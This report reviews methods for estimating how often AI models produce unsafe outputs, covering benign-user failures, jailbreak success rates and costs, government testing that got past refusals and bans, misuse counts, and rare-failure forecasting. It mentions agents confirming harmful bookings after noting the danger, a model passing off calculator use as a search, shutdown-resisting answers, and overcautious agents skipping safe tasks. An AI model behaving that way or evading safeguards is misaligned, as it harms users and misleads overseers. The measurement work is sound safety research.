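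The forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator and present the result as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor, but it did better than that assumption in the categories where the rate had changed by half or more.

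These comparisons test the simulation but not the grader, since the same grader labels both the predicted and the real replies. If the grader missed half of all harassment in both sets, the forecast would still look accurate, but the published rate would be half the true rate. The method also cannot measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, which need a different kind of estimate.

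Models rarely recognise the simulation as a test, which is an advantage over ordinary safety tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and nearly all traditional tests as evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a traditional test's failure rate will be too low, although the difficulty of the questions pushes that rate up.

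Researchers outside OpenAI can attempt a similar measurement with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. The resulting failure rates were, on average, within about a factor of three of OpenAI's production rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related failures than for the rest, because the public conversations contain so little agent work.

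### How a harmless prompt leads to an unsafe output

In *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define a secondary risk as a harmful response that completes the task in a benign prompt. A jailbreak does not qualify because its prompt is not benign. A hallucination, or invented fact, does not qualify either, because the researchers treat it as a failure to complete the task.

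Unsafe outputs to ordinary users include excessive responses and speculative advice. In an excessive response, the model answers the question and then adds something harmful. For example, an agent might correctly explain how to free up disk space, then recommend commands that could delete important files. In speculative advice, the model guesses at a purpose the user never mentioned. For example, it might tell someone who asks how to earn more money to join a high-risk drug trial.

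Chen and colleagues attribute both types to the way developers train models. A short prompt often leaves the user's purpose open, and training rewards answers that seem thorough. Suppose a model could give a short answer or a longer one with a dangerous addition, and both complete the task. Training gives the longer answer an extra helpfulness reward H and an extra safety penalty S, and it discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. The best solution to this training problem satisfies

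P(long) / P(short) = P₀(long) / P₀(short) × exp((λH − μS) / β)

Here P₀ is the probability before this training, λ and μ are the weights on helpfulness and safety, and β is the strength of the pull towards the original behaviour. If the safety penalty overlooks the dangerous addition, S is zero, and training makes the longer answer more likely relative to the short one. The researchers conclude only that the probability of a harmful response stays above zero. This is a weak result, because it would hold whether failures occurred in one conversation in ten or one in ten billion.

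In one study, researchers built a set of 650 benign prompts in eight categories of risk and tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. With randomly sampled prompts, the models gave harmful responses 10.5% to 25.5% of the time, depending on the model and the type of failure. The researchers then used a search program that reworded the prompts to provoke failures while keeping them natural and on topic, and the rates rose to between 50.7% and 75.8%. Human reviewers reached similar figures.

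Neither range is a base rate for ordinary users, because the researchers wrote the prompts with a risky response in mind and companies have since replaced the models. The difference between the ranges is more informative, because it means a model can handle one natural wording safely and fail on another. A user can't know which wording is dangerous. The paper calls its measure an "attack success rate" even though the simulated user is benign, so anyone who collects figures by name could easily count these as harm extracted by attackers.

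### When safety depends on the user

Kempermann and colleagues based their questions on Reddit posts and asked people with professional experience in health or finance to write profiles of users at three levels of vulnerability. The answers' score fell from 5 to 3 once the rating model was given a highly vulnerable user's profile. For moderately vulnerable people with health questions, the score was about 4. For the least vulnerable, it was 5 or 6, so a rating without the profile was, if anything, too strict.

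The rate of unsafe outputs depends on a product's users as well as its replies. If a company treated every answer scoring 3 or lower as unsafe, the typical answer in this study would count as safe for most people but unsafe for the highly vulnerable.

The researchers tested whether personal context in the prompt would close the gap between the two ratings. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, starting in one version with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety and in the other with those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. The added context helped, but neither version fully closed the gap. A company that grades conversations by their text alone will therefore probably still undercount unsafe outputs to vulnerable people, even when those people mention their circumstances.

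In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Disempowerment potential was more common when users appeared more vulnerable, which is another reason to estimate harm separately for each group of users.

### Agents that follow benign instructions

An agent acts by itself, so an unsafe action can cause harm before the user has had a chance to notice the mistake.

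*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 office tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a safe version; in this one, the water is at 32 °C. *SEAM* takes the outcome from the booking site's records, so the results do not depend on an AI judge.

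General-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. The rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% when the researchers added a sentence stating the conflict to the user's instruction, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the harmful actions. The agents had also opened the page containing the decisive information in at least 99.3% of runs. In most of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model wrote the conflict into its reasoning and confirmed the booking anyway.

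Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did much better, with harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less. In three of the five configurations tested, these models completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matched safe tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort had the best combination, with harmful actions in 3.6% of runs and 83.6% of the safe tasks completed. A failure rate for benign users should therefore be reported with a completion rate.

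These percentages are much higher than the rates from chat traffic because every task in the main test contains a hazard. To estimate the rate in real use, a company would multiply these percentages by the share of real tasks that contain a hazard. If that share were one in 10,000, an agent that failed half the time would cause harm in one in 20,000 tasks, and an agent that failed 3.6% of the time would cause harm in about one in 280,000.

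The count also depends on how a failure is defined. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers only coordinated, goal-directed actions towards a harmful outcome, and separates them from failures of capability. This definition is useful for studying why agents misbehave but too narrow for estimating harm, because a user loses just as much when an agent deletes a folder by mistake as when it does so deliberately.

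Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own internal use, which produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with the previous flagship model. Few of the people who set those tasks are likely to have been attackers, so this is almost a sample of benign users. But it covers only software work at one AI company, and the ratio between two models does not give a base rate unless the rate for one of them is known.

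## How often attackers succeed

An attack success rate comes from selected attacks rather than a random sample of conversations, so it is not a base rate. Real attackers also choose their own inputs, try again after a refusal, learn from the replies and share what works. The rate depends on which attacks the testers include and how hard they try, and the same model can score 2% on one set of attacks and 46% on another.

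### What happens when attackers retry

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 63% chance in 100. The chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

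Real tries are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try, so the formula underestimates how often a skilled attacker succeeds. It overestimates success if some requests are much harder than others. Suppose a model complies 2% of the time with half of all harmful requests and never with the other half. The average success rate for a single try is still 1%, but after 100 tries on each request, attackers have succeeded with only 43% of them, and more tries cannot raise that above 50%. The formula also overestimates success when an attacker repeats the same idea in slightly different words, because a model that resists the idea once will probably resist it again.

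Bans also limit retries. If each try has a 1% chance of success and each failed try has a 2% chance of a ban, an attacker has about a one in three chance of succeeding before losing the account, no matter how many times they are willing to try. The chance rises if the attacker can open a new account.

An attacker who succeeds can also help others by posting the attack online. Until the company blocks it, anyone who reads the post has a high chance of succeeding on the first try.

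Attackers differ in how long they persist. If 90% of attackers try once and 10% try 100 times, with the same 1% chance per independent try, about 7% of all attackers succeed. Nearly nine in ten of those who succeed are among the 10% who try 100 times. Assuming that every attacker makes the average of about 11 tries would give about 10%, which is too high. The risk model by Clymer and colleagues therefore uses the whole distribution of time that people put into an attempt, but tests of AI systems don't measure that distribution.

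### Success per attack

The simplest measurement compares a system's responses to harmful prompts with and without an attack. For MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard and sent them to 39 text systems. They then rewrote each prompt using several known kinds of jailbreak, sent the new versions to the same systems, and had the same AI evaluator judge all the responses. Their main measure is the "resilience gap":

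Resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

On average, 79.9% of responses were safe without an attack and 60.1% under attack, so the share of unsafe responses doubled from about 20% to 40%. All 39 systems did worse under attack, and 35 dropped by at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

The 20% in the first condition, which the researchers call "naive", is not a failure rate for benign users, because all the prompts concern hazards and the benchmark's simulated users include malicious people who ask directly. The gap therefore measures how much a jailbreak adds to a plain harmful request, and the comparison falls largely within the count of harm extracted by attackers.

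A small gap can also be a bad sign, because a system that gave everyone unsafe answers would have no gap. The gap was 6.4 points for sexual content, compared with 25.7 for hate, but systems gave safe responses to only 59% of the sexual-content prompts even without an attack.

The evaluator's errors make the size of the gap uncertain. On a set of responses to attack prompts that people had already labelled, it marked 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. If those error rates held in the main test, the correction for labelling errors would give a true unsafe rate under attack of

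(39.9 − 29.7) / (1 − 0.297 − 0.171) ≈ 19%

The same correction gives a negative number for the prompts without an attack, so the evaluator must have raised fewer false alarms there. Part of the gap may come from the evaluator making more mistakes on prompts with an attack. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy would be too low for a finished benchmark, though they consider its signal stable enough to grade systems. All 39 systems were anonymous models with open weights, so the results don't describe the leading commercial chatbots.

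The researchers also say that the score does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The 40% is an average over every combination of prompt and jailbreak. Someone who tried every jailbreak on the same request could have a chance far above 40% of getting at least one unsafe answer.

### Success for a given effort

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They assembled 1,500 attacks from known components, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

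An attack had to pass two shorter tests before the researchers ran it on all 72 requests in a domain. They called it a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of those requests. The table shows how many attacks met this standard in at least one domain and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one |
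|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of successful attacks about twelvefold for Grok and twenty-five-fold for Gemini. The models were the same with and without guidance, so either success rate reported alone would mostly reflect the testers' expertise.

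The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one, and ten successful attacks may be versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate by multiplying the price of a query by the number of queries per attack, the number of attacks tried before one works, and a correction for near-duplicates.

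To calculate the correction, they measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the simplest case, n successful attacks count equally and every pair has the same overlap ρ. The effective number of different attacks is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten attacks with an overlap of one half count as only 1.8 unrelated attacks, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as for ten unrelated ones. For the same reason, 100 similar tries count for much less than the 100 independent tries in the retry formula.

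By this second estimate, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581, depending on the domain. The estimate leaves out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. These figures assume the attacker drops unpromising attacks after a quick check. The costs are about five to eleven times higher if the attacker fully tests every attack. The models' ranking stayed the same throughout, so it is more reliable than the prices. The prices cover only queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

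The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, and the true cost could be just above it or far above it. When none of n randomly chosen attacks works, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 attacks. Testing twice as many attacks without a success would therefore have roughly doubled the lower limit on cost, even though the models were the same.

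Two features of the test make the models look safer than they are. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which a persistent person would use. Their automated grader also missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, and 33% in biology. If it missed successes equally often for every attack, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% standard. The misses must be somewhat uneven, because the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

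In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so security depends on the weakest model available. If so, an average success rate across models understates what attackers can achieve. When a company strengthens its safeguards, its own count of extracted harm may fall partly because attackers move to a competitor.

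*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the tests that IBTimes UK reported. In spring 2026, GAO staff tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, asking two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO measured effort in hours, and all four platforms produced a plan in less than 12. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the staff got past them every time. The staff then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

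Four successes in four tests is good evidence that determined people can often get what they want, but it does not give a precise rate. Even if the true success rate were 47%, four successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. The result also applies only to people who keep trying, since someone who gave up at the first refusal would have had a much lower chance. GAO notes that the time needed may depend on the topic and the user's experience.

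GAO got attack plans from Claude and ChatGPT, while Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship model. These results are compatible because a model can be very hard to break reliably and still give a patient person one dangerous answer. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, and its staff could adjust their approach as they went. They also tested a few months earlier, possibly on older models. Neither group measured whether the answers would let an attacker do more harm than other sources would.

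### How many people try

None of these tests measures the number of attackers, although extracted harm is proportional to it. The best evidence comes from the companies, which publish it in forms that are hard to use.

Account bans give the largest figures. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026. Its earlier transparency pages, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), give 690,000 for the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million for the second. The latest figures also cover violations of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so the nearly eightfold rise may not reflect a surge in attacks. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, and they could include someone in an unsupported country who wanted help with homework. The number of bans can also exceed the number of people banned, because one person can open many accounts.

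Anthropic upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026, or about 11%, compared with 3% in the previous six months. There were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans, and users who appeal may be more likely than others to be innocent, so the true share of mistaken bans could be well above or below 11%.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of them had used AI for tasks such as writing malware. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so 832 is a minimum for one kind of misuse at one company. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the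 rise could also reflect a change in which accounts left enough evidence to analyse.

Threat reports describe attackers in detail but don't count them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says its cases "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Estimating the typical attacker's skill from such cases would give far too high a figure.

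The number of attackers can be a poor guide to the number of victims. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. If a few operations like this account for most of the damage, a company should estimate small-scale and large-scale attackers separately.

Misuse is harder to count in biology because the same research can be useful or dangerous. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic's threat report includes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced biological work, and the company banned their accounts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* treats the report as clear evidence of attempted misuse, but also quotes Anthropic's warning that beneficial and harmful uses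 of biology are often difficult to tell apart. A ban shows that Anthropic considered an account too risky, but it doesn't establish that the account's owner sought a harmful result.

### The ChatGPT inquiries about weapons and poisons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the inquiries concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible.

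This is some of the most direct public evidence that people seek this kind of help, but it doesn't include the number of attackers or their success rate. According to a South Korean news report, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), nobody has established whether the users were planning crimes or testing the system. One user did mention possibly harming family members. Not everyone received a detailed answer, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many did.

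The sources differ on both the unit and the period. Pearl describes hundreds of users during the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes hundreds of users since that summer. The 이 article counts hundreds of inquiries. The annual rate could differ severalfold depending on which version is right.

Companies refer far fewer cases to the police. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of another Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's usual number at 15 to 30 a year. That number depends on the company's threshold for breaking a user's privacy, and staff reportedly argued for referring more cases. Using it as a count of dangerous users would leave out any whose plans seemed vague or whose threats seemed empty.

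Public collections of conversations, such as the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used, could in principle give an independent estimate of the share of attackers, since outside researchers can read them and apply a single definition of an attacker. But volunteers contributed the WildChat conversations, and someone planning a crime has good reason not to volunteer. People who enjoy testing a chatbot's limits may have less reason to stay away. Such a collection could therefore include too few serious criminals and too many curious testers, and neither group's share would carry over to a commercial service.

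### What detection misses

All the company figures count only attackers whom someone noticed. If a company detects D attackers, and they are a share d of all attackers, the true number is D/d. For 300 detected attackers, the true number is 600 if the company catches half and 3,000 if it catches a tenth. Publishing D alone leaves out this uncertainty, and better detection will look like more attacks.

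In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. At that time, it described checking uploads only against known material. For the second half, when it also described using classifiers, it gave a total of 5,005. The rise could partly reflect more users, more offenders or the additional detection. In the first half of 2026, about 84% of the company's reports still came from matching against known files, which cannot detect new material.

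A success rate calculated from detected attackers may be too low. Attackers who know how to get past a model's safeguards may also know how to avoid its monitoring, so the detected group would include too many who failed. Anthropic found almost no malicious use of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and attributes this partly to their safeguards. It would also have found almost none if attacks on those models had gone undetected.

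Some attackers use other people's accounts. In another case from the same report, a criminal group stole an access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of accounts would attribute that activity to the victim of the theft.

The detected attackers will also include some mislabelled benign users, whom the company would have to subtract before correcting for the attackers it missed.

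A company could estimate the share of attackers it misses by comparing two independent sources, as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose its monitoring identifies 200 attackers, tips from police and other companies identify 50, and ten people are on both lists. Monitoring caught ten of the 50 known from tips, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all attackers, the total would be about 1,000. This estimate will be too low if careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists. It also covers only the company's own service. Pearl points out that people can run models with openly available weights on their own computers and remove the training that makes the models refuse, and no company would have a record of those conversations.

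## Estimating rare harms at full scale

A failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen every day once millions of people use a system. If each query has a chance p of an unsafe output and people send n queries, the expected number of failures is n × p. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used for an attacker who tries n times.

Suppose a system fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. It will produce one unsafe output a day on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

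These chances assume that failures are independent. If a news story leads many people to ask the same dangerous question, failures will arrive in batches. With batches of ten, the average is still one failure a day, but only about one day in ten will have any.

A test of 3,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic has only a 0.3% chance of detecting such a failure even once. If the test found no failures, it would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 failures a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a failure. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 million prompts, enough to observe about 100 failures.

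Models with nearly perfect benchmark scores can have very different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999%, or 1,000 and 10 failures per million queries. On a test of 1,000 questions, the more reliable model would get a perfect score 99% of the time, but the other would still get one 37% of the time.

Even the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues are too small to measure such rare failures. Red teaming might find them, but it doesn't establish how probable they are, because the search favours prompts that cause failures, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

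### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on another. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced refusals in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion.

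The researchers use these probabilities to define three measures of risk.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if each of n queries gets one answer |

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ enormously. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is about 63%.

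Worst-query risk is the most useful measure of harm from attackers, since one person can find the most effective query and share it. Aggregate risk better reflects the experience of benign users, who mostly ask once and take the answer they get. But it approaches 100% once several failures are likely, so the sum of the elicitation probabilities, which is the expected number of failures, is a better estimate of total harm. Behaviour frequency counts queries that fail routinely, which are a problem for both groups.

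All three measures depend heavily on the riskiest queries, and a small test may contain none of them. The researchers therefore extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score that spreads out very small probabilities:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate, for each one, the share S of queries that score higher. To these ten points they fit a straight line:

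ln S = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this pattern holds, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, 170 times the probability expected for the riskiest of 1,000.

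The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale. The researchers offer only an informal argument that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern, so the main support for the method is that it worked in their tests.

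For the main test, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in much larger samples. To save computation, they usually measured each query's chance of producing one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

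The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these errors were on tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or waste auditors' time. In their experiments on very small models, the best estimation method depended on how bad each error was considered relative to the other. A company forecasting how often its model will help with weapons has good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate,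 even if it would not choose that method to forecast minor mistakes.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for useful instructions. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

Another experiment was closer to benign use because it had no attacker. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how often these instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts were off by about a factor of ten on average. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in real work.

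In these experiments, the larger sample was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, so even a small error in its slope would change the forecast greatly.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Jones and colleagues relied on one particular sentence because measuring the chance of any harmful answer can take thousands of tries per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of tries needed. To establish how much a single try can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

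| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the share of requests that produced any harmful answer, so one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as thousands. For the single try, the researchers also had each model choose its most likely word at every step instead of sampling at random, which may explain a little of the difference.

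Errors by the automated judge could matter more. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests that a model always handled safely. False alarms were probably rarer than that, since Olmo's figure was 17.9%, but the higher figures could still include some.

These results concern people who deliberately ask for harmful help, so they are evidence about attackers, but not about benign users or large commercial systems with additional safeguards. Few attackers would repeat one request 10,000 times, but the model would have just as many chances to fail if 10,000 people each asked once.

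To estimate such small chances with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a variant that gives harmful answers more often. They sample k answers from the variant, then weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it:

Estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / V(xᵢ)

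Here xᵢ is the i-th answer, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and V(xᵢ) is the probability that the variant does.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the variant does so half the time. In 500 answers, the variant gives about 250 harmful ones. If the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of these, each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct chance of one in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have seen no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

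The variant must stay fairly close to the original. If it fails in ways that the original almost never would, most of its harmful answers get negligible weights, and the estimate depends on the few that don't. The researchers therefore search for a variant that keeps the estimates stable. They matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on closed commercial models, though the companies could. It also works for queries from people who want nothing harmful. Angell and colleagues tried it on two models with 20 leading questions that might produce flattery and 20 that might produce invented facts. They chose leading questions because typical harmless prompts would almost never have produced either, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

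An experiment with rewording is relevant to both benign users and attackers. Another model, Grok 3, reworded 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. The new wordings were not designed to get past any safeguards, but they often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 wordings.

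Picking the worst of 25 estimates somewhat exaggerates the effect, because it favours wordings whose risk the method happened to overestimate. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect was large. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

The risk of one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the request. A large sample of real conversations can account for this with benign users, because it contains the wordings people use in roughly the right proportions. But an attacker who finds the worst wording can keep using it.

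### How far ordinary traffic stays the same

Both methods can predict failures in use only if future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same source. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of particular queries, so a company that wanted a figure for its whole service would also need a representative sample of its traffic. When Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen queries, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set, so the test set probably contained other rewordings of most of the unseen queries.

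For ordinary traffic, the assumption is reasonable over short periods, since most people ask about their own work and lives regardless of the model's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues measured how much changes in traffic affected their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They ran the model on conversations from its predecessor's users and from its own users, in the same simulated environment. The change in traffic alone would have made the forecasts wrong by at most a factor of about 2.5. Their 21-fold error in forecasting the use of a browser tool as a calculator seems to have come mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product.

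The much older WildChat conversations were only somewhat less useful, giving estimates that were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The researchers caution that new features, world events and seasonal habits can change what people ask, and that their results don't cover a sudden change in what a model can do.

These comparisons mostly involve failures common enough to count directly. The rarest failures are harder to predict, because two sets of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ greatly in their riskiest members. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, where they analyse the errors of the straight-line forecast. Suppose an unusually risky kind of query makes up a share r of all traffic. The chance that a test of m queries contains none while a deployment of n queries contains at least one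 is

(1 − r)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

If the share is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will contain none of these queries 99% of the time, although about ten will appear among the next million. The line will then be fitted only to the safer queries, so its forecast may be far too low even if the line fits the test results perfectly.

Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real prompts. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because one model wrote all their queries on a topic from the same instructions, while WildChat prompts come from many people with different aims. Toxic prompts are also not typical of benign use, so the forecasts could still be more accurate for ordinary conversations.

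A forecast fitted to all of a company's traffic together could also reveal almost nothing about benign users. It uses the ten highest scores among 1,000 queries, and if attackers sent 1% of those queries, all ten scores could be theirs. The company should therefore separate the groups before fitting the line. Even then, a single attacker mislabelled as benign could provide one of the ten points and noticeably change the forecast.

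### Why attackers break the assumption

Attackers adapt to the model, so their queries change in response to the test and the fixes that follow it. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who do not adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may do so.

An adaptive search can also reach a rare failure with far fewer tries than random sampling. To estimate rare failures, Eshra and colleagues generate random prompts, keep those whose answers come closest to the failure, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the closest tenth, the search reaches a one-in-a-million failure in six rounds. With 200 prompts a round, that takes 1,200 prompts, whereas random sampling would need about a million to produce one such failure on average.

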